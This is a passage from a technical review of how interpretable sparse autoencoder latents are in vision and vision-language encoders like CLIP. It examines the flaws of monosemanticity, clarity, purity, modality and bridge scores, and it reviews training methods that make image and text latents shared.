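| 22 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.83) | 0.23 (0.87) | 0.18 (1.00) |
| 23 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.82) | 0.22 (0.89) | 0.12 (1.00) |
| Joint embedding | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.16 (0.82) | 0.23 (0.89) | 0.13 (1.00) |

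The average scores are much lower than the best scores, and at layer 11 the typical latent scores barely higher than the neurons. But in the joint embedding, about 90% of latents scored higher than the neurons, even when the dictionary had no more latents than the layer had neurons. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself separates concepts and that extra width is not necessary. Three other image encoders showed the same pattern. At equal width, their best neurons scored 0.01 and their best latents scored between 0.59 and 0.83.

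Stricter sparsity raised the scores further but worsened reconstruction. R² was 74.9% with 50 active latents per image, 66.8% with 20, and 31.3% with one. The Matryoshka dictionaries had higher best scores than the BatchTopK dictionaries in most settings, but their R² was usually lower, by 2 or 3 points in the narrower dictionaries.

### Why every neuron scores 0.01

The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform. According to the paper's appendix, they average 0.0135 at every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so the best and worst of roughly a thousand neurons both round to 0.01. These neurons are probably not all equally polysemantic.

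A unit that responded equally to every image would score the average similarity of all pairs of images, and the neurons' scores appear to be little more than that average. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP encoder instead of DINOv2, the neurons' average score rose to 0.48. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.485 as the baseline similarity of ImageNet images in CLIP's embedding.

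The cause is the rescaling step, which subtracts a unit's minimum activation and divides by its range. The division doesn't affect the final score, because the range cancels between the numerator and denominator. The subtraction affects neurons but not latents. A latent is exactly zero on most images, so its minimum is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. A neuron takes positive and negative values, and its minimum is set by the most extreme of the 50,000 images. Subtracting that minimum moves the activation for an ordinary image well above zero, often near the middle of the range, so it counts as a partial activation.

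This background can give even a perfect detector a low score. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images show parrots, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a neuron reaches its maximum on all of them and half its range on nearly all the others. The parrots account for 2% of the total activation, and pairs of parrots account for 0.04% of the total weight. The neuron scores about 0.014, one standard deviation above the average neuron. Subtracting the resting level first raises the score to 0.9.

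The two units in the five-image example differ in the same way. Their strongest images are identical, and the gap between 0.90 and 0.28 comes entirely from the neuron's half-strength response to two other images. Whether that response should count against the neuron depends on what the score is for. If the rest of the network reacts to small changes in the neuron's value, then the neuron does carry information about many things. But the score does not test whether the neuron's strongest images are unrelated, which is what people usually mean when they call a neuron polysemantic.

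The 90% figure is also less impressive because all neurons score about 0.0135, and a latent counts as better if it scores even slightly higher. If latents were active on random sets of images, perhaps half of them would score higher.

The latents' average scores of around 0.2 in the late layers still reflect real coherence, because a random set of images has an expected score of only 0.0135, however few images it contains. Latents probably also have some advantage over neurons, because participants in Rao and colleagues' user study who looked at sample images also found latents more consistent than CLIP neurons, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

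### Rare latents and broad concepts

The score does not account for how many images a unit responds to. A latent active on only two images has one pair, so its score is that pair's similarity. If the two images are near-duplicates, such as consecutive shots of the same scene, the latent scores close to 1, even though two images are hardly enough to identify a concept.

Wide dictionaries have many chances to produce such latents. At layer 22, in a BatchTopK dictionary with 1,024 latents, the same width as the layer, each latent is active on an average of about 960 of the 50,000 validation images. With 64 times as many latents, the average falls to about 18. The best score in the widest dictionaries is 1.00 at every layer. A score that high requires images with practically identical embeddings, and the koala latent's 0.9 suggests that different photographs of one concept are rarely that similar.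 The perfect scores are therefore more likely to come from near-duplicates than from unusually pure concepts.

Small sets of images also produce extremely low scores. The worst latent in the widest dictionaries scored −0.14, far below any neuron. Comparing the best of 65,536 latents with the best of 1,024 neurons therefore favours the latents, both because there are more of them and because each score is based on fewer images. The averages are a better guide to the effect of width. In the later layers, they rise up to an expansion factor of about 4 or 8 and then fall.

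Very wide dictionaries also look worse when measured against labelled concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to annotated concepts and scores how well they follow changes to those concepts. For dictionaries trained on CLIP, this score often peaked at an intermediate size and then fell sharply. The fall was milder for DINOv2, and on one of the two datasets the score of Matryoshka dictionaries kept improving up to the largest size. The best width therefore depends on the encoder, the type of dictionary and the measure.

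Broad concepts have the opposite problem to near-duplicates. A latent that responds perfectly to birds scores lower than one that responds perfectly to koalas, because pictures of birds vary more. Pach and colleagues showed this effect on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. They trained a Matryoshka dictionary with nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, matching the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last.

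They also measured how specific each latent was by finding, for each pair of its top 16 images, the lowest branch of the species tree that contained both. The average depth of that branch was 3.33 in the first group, 2.92 in the second and 4.06 in the last, so specificity rose overall but not steadily. The low scores of the early latents may reflect broad concepts, mixed concepts or both, and the score does not distinguish these cases.

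The choice of encoder for measuring similarity introduces a related bias. A person who knows Brazil can see what connects the images that activate Stevens and colleagues' Brazil latent, but DINOv2 was trained without captions and may well place those images far apart. A low score can therefore mean that the encoder does not represent the concept. Using CLIP to measure similarity would reduce this problem, but CLIP's latents would then be scored using CLIP's own embeddings.

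The scale of the scores also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. A score of 0.5 is far above the baseline of 0.01 with DINOv2, but almost at the baseline with CLIP. With CLIP, the latents of the dictionaries on ViT-L/14 averaged 0.52 to 0.63, and the neurons averaged 0.48. The latents still scored higher, but the difference looks much smaller than with DINOv2.

### Agreement with human judgement

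Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions. Each question showed two grids, one for each of two units, with the 16 ImageNet training images that most activated the unit. Three people chose the grid whose images looked more similar to each other, and the majority decided. In total, 71 people took part through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The units were a random sample of CLIP neurons and of latents from three dictionaries, two trained on CLIP and one on SigLIP, a similar encoder.

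The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This figure is calculated as if all sizes of score difference were equally common, and the raw share over the 1,000 questions is about 81%. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Measuring similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2 hardly changed agreement.

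The score is therefore a good guide when two units' scores differ a lot, but close to useless when they differ by less than 0.1. That limits its value for ranking dictionaries, since the averages for different widths at the same layer are mostly within 0.1 of each other. An average over thousands of latents is much less noisy than a single score, but the study did not test whether people would notice a difference this small between dictionaries.

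The participants also judged only the top 16 images, while the score uses all 50,000. Their judgments and the score are closely related for a sparse latent but can differ completely for a neuron, as the parrot example shows. The published agreement figures do not separate questions that compared a neuron with a latent from questions that compared two latents. Separating them would show directly whether people find the neurons' top images as incoherent as a score of 0.01 implies.

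Even for latents, the top images can exaggerate how consistently a unit responds to one concept. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues looked at images from the whole range of activation in a BatchTopK dictionary with 8,192 latents, trained on CLIP ViT-L/14. One latent's strongest images showed polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food. Another responded most strongly to surgeons and operating rooms, and more weakly to shoes, x-rays and football. Both ranked among the 450 highest-scoring latents. This can happen because the formula gives little weight to weak activations. A pair of images at a tenth of the maximum activation has a hundredth of the weight of a pair at the maximum.

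### Clarity and class purity

Clarity, a measure that Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the weights. It takes the set $\mathcal{I}_i$ of images on which unit $i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and averages the similarity over all pairs in the set:

$$\text{Clarity}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_i|(|\mathcal{I}_i|-1)} \sum_{\substack{j,k \in \mathcal{I}_i \\ j \neq k}} s_{jk} .$$

A dictionary's score is the average over all units with enough activating images. Qin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001, so weak responses count as much as strong ones, and required only two images, so a unit can score high on a single pair of near-duplicates. In the five-image example, the latent's Clarity is 0.90. The neuron exceeds the threshold on four images, which form six pairs, so its Clarity is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, even lower than its MS.

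Qin and colleagues used Clarity to compare two published dictionaries with Sparse CLIP, a version of CLIP that they trained from the start with a very wide, non-negative output. They used the original CLIP encoder to measure similarity on ImageNet and on 800,000 web images.

| Representation | ImageNet | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the image set | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| Joseph and colleagues' dictionary | 0.519 | 0.509 |
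| Daujotas's dictionary | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.557 |

On ImageNet, the two dictionaries score only about 7% of the way from the baseline to a perfect 1. The low threshold may be part of the reason, since Joseph and colleagues' dictionary has 916 latents above it per image and Daujotas's has more than 10,000. Clarity also leaves out units that never activate. On ImageNet, fewer than half of the latents in either dictionary were active, compared with more than 85% of the units in Sparse CLIP. The table has no row for ordinary neurons, so it does not show whether latents are cleaner than neurons.

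In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (2025), Yan and colleagues also measured monosemanticity, mainly to study how images and text differ. Pach and colleagues object that the metrics Yan's group used compare random samples and ignore activation values. Ignoring the values could be an advantage in a comparison with neurons, because a unit's resting level no longer affects the result once a researcher has chosen its images by rank.

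Class purity, which uses labels instead of similarity, is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. In Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary for CLIP, average purity on ImageNet was 0.144, so on average about six in seven of a latent's activating images came from outside its most common class. Some of this impurity is harmless, because a latent for yellow or for a visual style should respond to many classes.

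Purity and MS can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. On ImageNet, a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty had a slightly higher MS than the BatchTopK dictionary of the same width (0.456 against 0.437), but its purity was only 0.002. A unit active on every image would have a purity of 0.001, because the ImageNet validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size. The ReLU latents were therefore active on a very wide range of images, which their average MS did not reflect.

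### Using the score as a target

With the fast formula, a dictionary can be trained directly for a high score. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed the average score of each training batch and added a penalty for low values to the usual loss, which made training take 4% longer. For the BatchTopK dictionary on CLIP, the average score on a large photo collection rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while R² fell only from 0.786 to 0.781. Purity on ImageNet rose from 0.144 to 0.462, even though training used no class labels. The latent for polar bears now responded mostly to bears even at its weaker activations.

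A model trained to optimize a measure can also exploit its weaknesses. When the researchers applied the penalty directly while fine-tuning an image classifier, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They solved this by adding an extra layer and applying the penalty there. In one example, a unit was active on 2,837 images without the penalty and on 73 with it. The 73 images were consistent, but a unit can always raise its score by dropping its less typical images, which also raises purity. A latent for bears could narrow to polar bears on ice, and both measures would rise. Reporting how many images each latent responds to would reveal this narrowing.

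*TEVI* (2026), a method for editing CLIP's image embeddings, uses the MS to choose training settings. It first discards dictionaries with high reconstruction error or many dead latents, then picks the learning rate and expansion factor with the best MS. Filtering first is sensible because a dictionary with one active latent per image would have a high MS but very poor reconstruction. The filtering does not correct the score's bias toward narrow concepts.

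### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would make neurons as sparse as the latents before scoring them. One way is to choose a threshold $t$ for each neuron that leaves it active on as many images as a typical latent, and replace its activation $a$ with $\max(a - t, 0)$. In the five-image example, any threshold from 0.5 to just below 1 gives the neuron the same score as the latent, 0.90. Strongly negative values would need a separate test, since a neuron may respond to one concept at each end of its range. Another way is to keep only the 20 largest neuron activations for each image, which is close to how BatchTopK selects latents.

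The comparison also depends on which neurons serve as the baseline. On ViT-L/14, the baseline was coordinates of the residual stream and of the joint embedding. Neurons inside the MLPs would probably be harder to beat.

To control for near-duplicates, researchers could instead require a minimum number of activating images, remove near-duplicates from the test set, or compare each latent with random image sets of the same size. With the fast formula, all of this takes seconds per dictionary.

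Finally, scoring a dictionary with random directions would show how much of the score comes from sparsity alone. Olson and colleagues used this control in their WordNet test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for CLIP ViT-B/32, pairing Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries from four layers with randomly initialized ones of the same design.

Its results on language models are a reason for caution. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best of several dictionaries with partly frozen random weights explained 7.8% less variance than a fully trained one. It was 4.0% worse at classification from a single latent and 1.0% better at making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. These tests measure usefulness rather than coherence, and Gemma is not an image encoder. But if random directions perform nearly as well on CLIP, much of the latents' advantage in MS would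 come from the sparsity rule rather than the learned directions.

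## Whether latents respond to both images and text

The scores in the previous section use only images. A dictionary trained on CLIP's joint embedding also encodes captions, so a latent for parrots could respond to the sentence "a parrot on a branch" as well as to a photograph of one. A latent is shared if it responds to both and has the same meaning in each. If photographs and captions activate separate parrot latents, the dictionary shows a modality split. Researchers have proposed several scores to distinguish these cases, but the scores can give conflicting results for the same latent.

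### The modality score

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure how a latent's activation divides between images and text. Let $\bar z_s^{\,\text{img}}$ be the mean activation of latent $s$ over all images, including those where it is zero, and $\bar z_s^{\,\text{txt}}$ its mean over all captions. The modality score is

$$\text{modality}_s = \frac{\bar z_s^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar z_s^{\,\text{img}} + \bar z_s^{\,\text{txt}}} .$$

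A score of 1 means that only images activate the latent, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both activate it equally. A latent with a mean activation of 0.30 on images and 0.02 on captions scores 0.30 / 0.32 = 0.94. Using means instead of totals matters because COCO, the photograph dataset used in much of this work, has about five captions per picture. With totals, a latent that responds equally to both would score only 0.17.

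The mean combines how often a latent is active with how strongly. The latent that scores 0.94 might respond to captions as often as to images but a fifteenth as strongly, or just as strongly but a fifteenth as often. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses squared activations instead, and counts a latent as shared if its score lies between 0.05 and 0.95. With squared activations, a latent that responds more weakly to captions scores 0.996 and counts as an image latent, while one that responds to them less often still scores 0.94 and counts as shared. Counts of shared latents are therefore hard to compare across papers.

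The score also does not measure whether a latent responds to the same concept in images and text. A latent that responds to parrots in photographs and kitchens in captions can score 0.5. The score is unreliable for rare latents, since a latent that is active on only one input must score 0 or 1.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, applied a similar idea to CLIP's own neurons. For each matching image and caption, they calculated the image's share of the neuron's absolute value, then averaged the shares over more than 10,000 pairs. To test the resulting groups, they deleted neurons and trained classifiers on the rest. CLIP's neurons specialized only slightly by this test. Deleting the 426 most image-dominated of 1,024 neurons lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% for deleting 426 random neurons. Deleting the 554 most text-dominated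 neurons lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for deleting 554 random ones.

### The bridge score

The modality score looks at one latent at a time, so it cannot show that an image latent and a text latent represent the same thing. Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score for this purpose. For latents $s$ and $t$ with decoder directions $d_s$ and $d_t$, it is

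$$B_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_s^{\text{img}}\, z_t^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_s \cdot d_t) ,$$

where the average runs over matching image–caption pairs. The first factor is large if $s$ tends to be active on a picture when $t$ is active on its caption. The second is the cosine similarity of the two directions, provided both have length 1.

Suppose that an image latent for surfboards and a text latent for surfing are active together on 2% of pairs, with values of 0.5 and 0.4. Their product averages 0.004 over all pairs. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the bridge score is 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012. A shared latent can also have a bridge to itself, with $s = t$ and a cosine similarity of 1.

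The weakness of the bridge score is that it can be high for latents that are active together but unrelated in meaning. If one latent has the value 0.8 on every photograph, another has the value 0.8 on every caption, and their cosine similarity is 0.05, their bridge score is 0.032. That is more than 25 times the score of the surfing pair, although neither latent carries any information about which caption belongs to which picture. Subtracting the product of the two mean activations would reduce this score to zero, but the published formula does not do this.

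### The multimodal monosemanticity score

A third measure asks whether the images and captions that activate one latent resemble each other. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the MonoSemanticity score to two modalities. They collect all test images and captions on which a latent is active, with activations $a_i$ for the images and $b_j$ for the captions. A separate image-and-text encoder supplies the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of image $i$ and caption $j$. The multimodal monosemanticity score (MMS) is the weighted average

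$$\text{MMS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j} ,$$

and it is set to zero if the latent never responds to one of the two modalities.

Suppose a latent has activations of 1.0 and 0.5 on two photographs of surfers, 0.2 on a caption about surfing and 0.1 on a caption about a kitchen. If the surfing caption has a similarity of 0.3 to each photograph and the kitchen caption 0.1, the MMS is 0.105 / 0.45 = 0.23. Without the kitchen caption it would be 0.30. The MMS can therefore detect the latent for parrots and kitchens, which the modality score misses. It also doesn't require matched image-caption pairs, because the similarities come from the separate encoder.

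The MMS cannot detect an imbalance between a latent's responses to images and text. Multiplying every caption activation by ten changes the numerator and denominator equally, so a latent that barely responds to text can score as high as a balanced one, even if only a single fitting caption activates it. A low positive score is also weak evidence of shared meaning, since even unrelated pictures and captions can have a positive similarity in the separate encoder. Convincing evidence that a latent is shared requires both a modality score near the middle and an MMS well above that of random pairs.

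### How activation divides between images and text

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries on the joint embeddings of four models. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 are trained to match images with text, while AIMv2 is autoregressive, meaning it is trained to predict the next element of a sequence. The 600,000 embeddings, each scaled to length 1, came from COCO's images and captions.

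For every model, the modality scores clustered at the extremes, with a smaller group near 0.5. When the researchers weighted each latent by its mean activation, the group near 0.5 almost disappeared, so nearly all activation falls on single-modality latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same pattern for TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries on the same four models and photographs, with only five active latents per input.

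Part of this activation probably represents the modality gap rather than a particular concept. According to Bhalla and colleagues, two CLIP embeddings of the same modality have an average cosine similarity of around 0.3, while an image and a text embedding average about zero. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity of all pairs is roughly the squared length of the mean vector, so about 30% of each embedding's squared length comes from a component shared by all images, or by all captions. The dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues add up decoder directions without adding back a separate offset, so some latents have to supply this shared component. These latents would be active on nearly every input of one modality and dominate any average weighted by activation.

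Dhimoïla and colleagues found latents of this kind in a different type of dictionary. A group of highly active text latents had nearly identical directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two were ever active on the same input, and together they covered 46% of all inputs, or most of the text half. In effect, they were slight variations on one constant vector for text. Subtracting each modality's mean before training would remove this constant and show how much of the split remains.

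Kaushik and colleagues used a more lenient test, which a latent passes if it is active on at least one of 10,000 images and at least one of their captions. The table shows their results for ordinary TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents per input.

| Encoder | Training pairs | Images only | Captions only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | COCO | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| SigLIP2 | Web images | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
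| AIMv2 | Web images | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |

By this test, about two thirds of the CLIP dictionary's latents respond to both modalities. This is consistent with the histograms, because even a latent with a modality score of 0.94 or 0.999 counts as responding to both. Many image latents occasionally respond to a caption, but these responses can add up to very little activation. By these counts, the split between modalities is a matter of degree. Kaushik and colleagues define a fully split dictionary as one in which an image and a caption never share an active latent, and none of these dictionaries comes close to that.

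The split also depends on how the sparse representation is trained. Qin and colleagues applied the same modality-score method to Sparse CLIP and found that most of its units respond to both images and text. Sparse CLIP's training directly compares the sparse vectors of images and captions. Because those vectors contain no negative numbers, a matching pair can only be similar if some of the same units are active in both. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on reconstruction alone, which does not favor using the same latents for an image and its caption.

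### Which latents return in a second run

These findings would mean little if the split latents changed with every training run. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each from a different random seed. Their stability score is the average similarity of paired decoder directions, under the one-to-one pairing that makes it highest:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\, \frac{1}{c} \sum_{s=1}^{c} d_s \cdot d'_{\pi(s)} ,$$

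where $c$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is the pairing. Identical dictionaries would score 1. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.16.

Stability was much higher, at 0.92, for the 512 latents with the highest mean activation, which account for about 99% of all activation. Together, the two stability figures imply that the other 3,584 directions match at an average of at most about 0.05, so they have almost nothing in common between runs.

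Some of these rare latents are easy to interpret, such as ones the researchers found for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Typical frequent latents represented "red" or "two women". Claims about how images and text divide are still much safer for the frequent latents, most of which reappear in every run. The frequent group presumably also includes any latents that only supply the constant part of a modality, which should be easy to recover in every run.

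The split could also have come from the proportion of images to captions in the training data. To test this, the researchers trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Increasing the share of either images or captions produced more latents of that kind. In two-dimensional maps of the decoder directions, the most active latents of both kinds looked much the same across mixtures. These maps are weaker evidence than the stability scores, because a flat map distorts distances and the researchers compared them by eye.

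### Why a parrot latent can ignore the word "parrot"

If image latents simply encoded "this is an image", their directions should separate images from text. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all embeddings onto each decoder direction and measured how accurately the projections classified them as image or text. An accuracy of 1 means the direction lies along the modality gap, and 0.5 means it carries no information about modality.

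The directions of many of the most active latents were excellent at distinguishing images from text, as expected of latents that supply the constant part. But a substantial number of directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance. This is puzzling because most latents are active for only one modality, and one would expect the direction of such a latent to distinguish images from text.

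They attribute this to the sparsity rule, which sets a latent to zero unless its encoder score is high enough. Suppose photographs of parrots score 0.40 on a latent, captions about parrots score 0.30, and the cut-off is 0.35. The latent is then active on every parrot photograph and no parrot caption, so its modality score is 1, even though the captions scored three quarters as high as the photographs.

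The same direction is a poor classifier of images versus text. If 1% of the images and 1% of the captions are about parrots, and everything else scores about zero, the best cut-off labels the parrot photographs as images and everything else as text. It gets 1% of the images and all the captions right, which is 50.5% accuracy on a balanced set. A small difference in scores on a few inputs is enough to produce a pure image latent.

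The autoencoder must still reconstruct the captions, so training can add another parrot latent with a slightly different direction, on which captions score 0.40 and photographs 0.30. Competition between latents strengthens the effect. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each caption, so a few latents tuned to text can push the image latent out of the code.

This explanation is plausible, but Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram and do not test it directly. A test could compare captions' scores on the image latent before the sparsity rule applies. If the explanation is right, captions about parrots should score just below the cut-off and well above unrelated captions, and lowering the cut-off should move the latent's modality score towards 0.5. If they score no higher than unrelated captions, the latent's direction does not represent the concept in text. A related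 possibility, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue for in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, is that the concept itself points in somewhat different directions in the two modalities.

### Do linked pairs carry the alignment?

CLIP matches pictures with captions, so information about content must pass between the modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that pairs of single-modality latents with high bridge scores connect the two. In their examples, an image latent for surfboards links to various text latents for related descriptions, and a text latent for bananas links to image latents for bananas on a table, held in a hand or cut up.

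The links are real, but some such links have to exist in any split dictionary. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of an image embedding and $\hat y$ that of its caption, each is a sum of decoder directions, so

$$\hat x \cdot \hat y = \sum_{s,t} z_s^{\text{img}}\, z_t^{\text{txt}}\,(d_s \cdot d_t) .$$

The average of the right-hand side over matching pairs is the sum of all bridge scores, so the scores just divide up the average similarity of matching embeddings. If images and captions share no latents, any positive similarity must come from pairs of different latents.

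Kaushik and colleagues use the same sum to prove that if a matching pair has a similarity above $c$ but no active latent in common, at least one image direction and one text direction must have a cosine similarity of at least $c$ divided by the product of the two codes' total activations. This minimum can be very low. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured an average total activation of 2.65 per code for a BatchTopK dictionary on CLIP. If both codes have that total and the pair's similarity is 0.3, the minimum is only 0.04.

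Average similarity also differs from alignment, because a link that adds equally to the similarity of all pairs doesn't help match an image to its caption. The claim would need evidence that single-modality latents are what separates correct matches from incorrect ones. It would be doubtful if removing those latents barely affected matching.

Dhimoïla and colleagues ran that test by removing all single-modality latents from the codes, rebuilding the embeddings and measuring how often these still matched an image or caption to its partner among 256 candidates. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings do this 97% of the time on pairs from LAION, a large web collection. The researchers also calculated the percentage, shown in the table, of the total bridge score that involves at least one shared latent. The narrower dictionaries have an expansion factor of 8 and about 20 active latents per input,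 and the wider ones have an expansion factor of 64 and about 50 active latents.

| Dictionary on CLIP | Bridge total involving a shared latent, narrower | Fall in matching accuracy, narrower | Bridge total involving a shared latent, wider | Fall in matching accuracy, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32% | 13 points | 63% | −2 points |
| JumpReLU | 49% | 6 points | 59% | 3 points |
| TopK | 66% | 5 points | 64% | 2 points |
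| BatchTopK | 49% | 5 points | 73% | 9 points |

For BatchTopK, the design that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, removing every single-modality latent lowered performance by 5 to 9 percentage points. Shared latents were thus enough for most but not all of the matching, which counts against the idea that it depends mainly on pairs of single-modality latents. Dhimoïla and colleagues accept that some single-modality latents in ordinary dictionaries carry information about content. Their stronger claim, that shared latents carry the whole alignment, is about dictionaries trained with an extra term that favours shared latents.

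The table also suggests that the bridge score may be a poor guide to what matching requires. Shared latents are involved in more of the bridge total in the wider BatchTopK dictionary than in the narrower one, yet removing the single-modality latents does more harm there.

Two features of the test favour shared latents. The cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 are generous, so a latent with 94% of its squared activation on images is kept. Finding a partner among 256 random candidates is also fairly easy, because a rough idea of the subject is often enough. Distinguishing a surfer on a wave from one on the beach might depend more on the latents that were removed.

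Kaushik and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by comparing each picture's sparse code with the codes of the class names. This comparison ignores the similarity between different latents, so only latents active in both codes can contribute. Accuracy was 30.3% with a TopK dictionary and 17.8% with a BatchTopK dictionary, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing and 68.6% with the original embeddings. Reconstruction error explains some of the drop from the original embeddings. The rest suggests that much of CLIP's alignment is between different latents, as the bridge picture implies, although many of those latents may be partly shared.

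The evidence supports a weaker claim, that links between different latents matter but those latents often respond to both images and text. The missing experiment would delete the shared latents, keep the single-modality ones, and compare the result with deleting random latents that have the same total activation. If matching collapsed only when the shared latents were deleted, the links between single-modality latents would be a by-product of the split rather than how CLIP connects images with text.

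## Training methods that make images and text share latents

The split between image and text latents may reflect how CLIP represents concepts, or it may result from how researchers train dictionaries. The usual loss measures only reconstruction, so it does not favour a single latent for parrots over separate ones for parrot photographs and captions. Several groups have changed the encoder or the loss to encourage sharing, and one group has changed CLIP itself.

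### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder scores every latent in a single pass. If two latents have similar directions, both get high scores for the same part of the embedding. The matching-pursuit SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, avoids this by choosing latents one after another. It starts with a residual $r_0 = v - b$, which is the whole activation minus the offset, and repeats the same step:

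$$s = \arg\max_{j}\, d_j \cdot r_t , \qquad a = d_s \cdot r_t , \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - a\, d_s .$$

It finds the direction $d_s$ that best fits the residual, adds $a$ to the value of that latent, and subtracts $a d_s$ from the residual. Because each direction has length 1, the new residual is perpendicular to $d_s$, and its squared length falls by exactly $a^2$. An extra step never makes the reconstruction worse, so researchers can allow more active latents after training. TopK dictionaries can get worse when they use more latents than they did in training.

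Suppose a photograph of a parrot has the embedding 0.8 × image + 0.6 × parrot, where "image" is a component common to all photographs and the two directions are perpendicular. The dictionary also contains a near-copy of the image direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the image direction and 0 to the parrot direction. The dot products are 0.8 for image, 0.76 for the near-copy and 0.6 for parrot, so a rule that keeps the two highest drops the parrot. Matching pursuit subtracts the image component first, which leaves 0.6 × parrot. The near-copy's dot product with this remainder is 0, so the method selects the parrot latent next. For a caption with the embedding 0.8 × text + 0.6 × parrot, it subtracts the text component and then selects the same parrot latent.

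The paper's hypothesis for why its dictionaries share more latents is that early steps remove what is specific to one modality and later steps find what images and text have in common. It tested dictionaries with five active latents per input on COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The modality scores of TopK and BatchTopK latents clustered near 0 and 1, while those of the matching-pursuit latents were spread much more evenly, with many near 0.5. The paper shows this in histograms without giving counts.

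Later measurements by Dhimoïla and colleagues are less favourable. They trained a matching-pursuit dictionary on CLIP ViT-B/32, with 20 active latents per input and an expansion factor of 8. Shared latents were involved in only 25% of its total bridge score, compared with 32% to 66% for the four ordinary designs. Removing the single-modality latents lowered matching accuracy by 22 points, compared with 5 to 13 points for the others. The two papers used different image collections and sparsity levels, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a histogram of modality scores counts every latent once, however rarely it is active, so it can show an even spread even when a few very active single-modality latents have a large effect on matching.

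Matching pursuit does reconstruct well, with an R² of 0.86 in the same comparison, against 0.78 for TopK and BatchTopK. It is slower, because each active latent requires its own comparison with the whole dictionary and these comparisons must run in sequence. It is also greedy, so it does not revise early choices.

It also allows duplicates. The group of nearly identical text latents described in the previous section came from this type of dictionary. Once the algorithm has subtracted one of them, almost nothing remains for the others to reconstruct, so they are never active together and cause no reconstruction error. Training therefore does little to remove them.

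### A lower penalty for using the same latent

Kaushik and colleagues keep the TopK encoder and change the loss. Their group-sparse SAE receives matching pairs, an image embedding $x$ with code $z$ and a caption embedding $y$ with code $w$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{s} \sqrt{z_s^2 + w_s^2} .$$

If the image and its caption both set the same latent to 1, the last term is $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$. If the image sets one latent to 1 and the caption sets another to 1, it is 1 + 1 = 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases. For a given total activation on one latent, the group penalty is also lower when the image and caption activate it more equally. Activations of 1.8 and 0.2 give a penalty of 1.81, compared with 1.41 for two activations of 1.

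The full method also masks a random 20% of the latents at each training step, before TopK is applied. The mask is the same for an image and its caption, so TopK selects from the same remaining latents for both. Masking frequently used latents also lets rarely used ones become active, which reduces the number of dead latents.

For SigLIP2, the number of latents, out of 12,288, that were active on both images and captions rose from 3,206 with an ordinary TopK dictionary to 6,972 with the full method. Dead latents fell from 5,258 to 1,875. AIMv2 improved less, with shared latents rising from 2,152 to 3,910 and 7,977 latents still never activating. These counts use the lenient test from the previous section.

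The ImageNet test from the previous section is harder. It compares each picture's code with the codes of the class names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | TopK | Group penalty | Group penalty and mask | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 45.1 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 68.6 |
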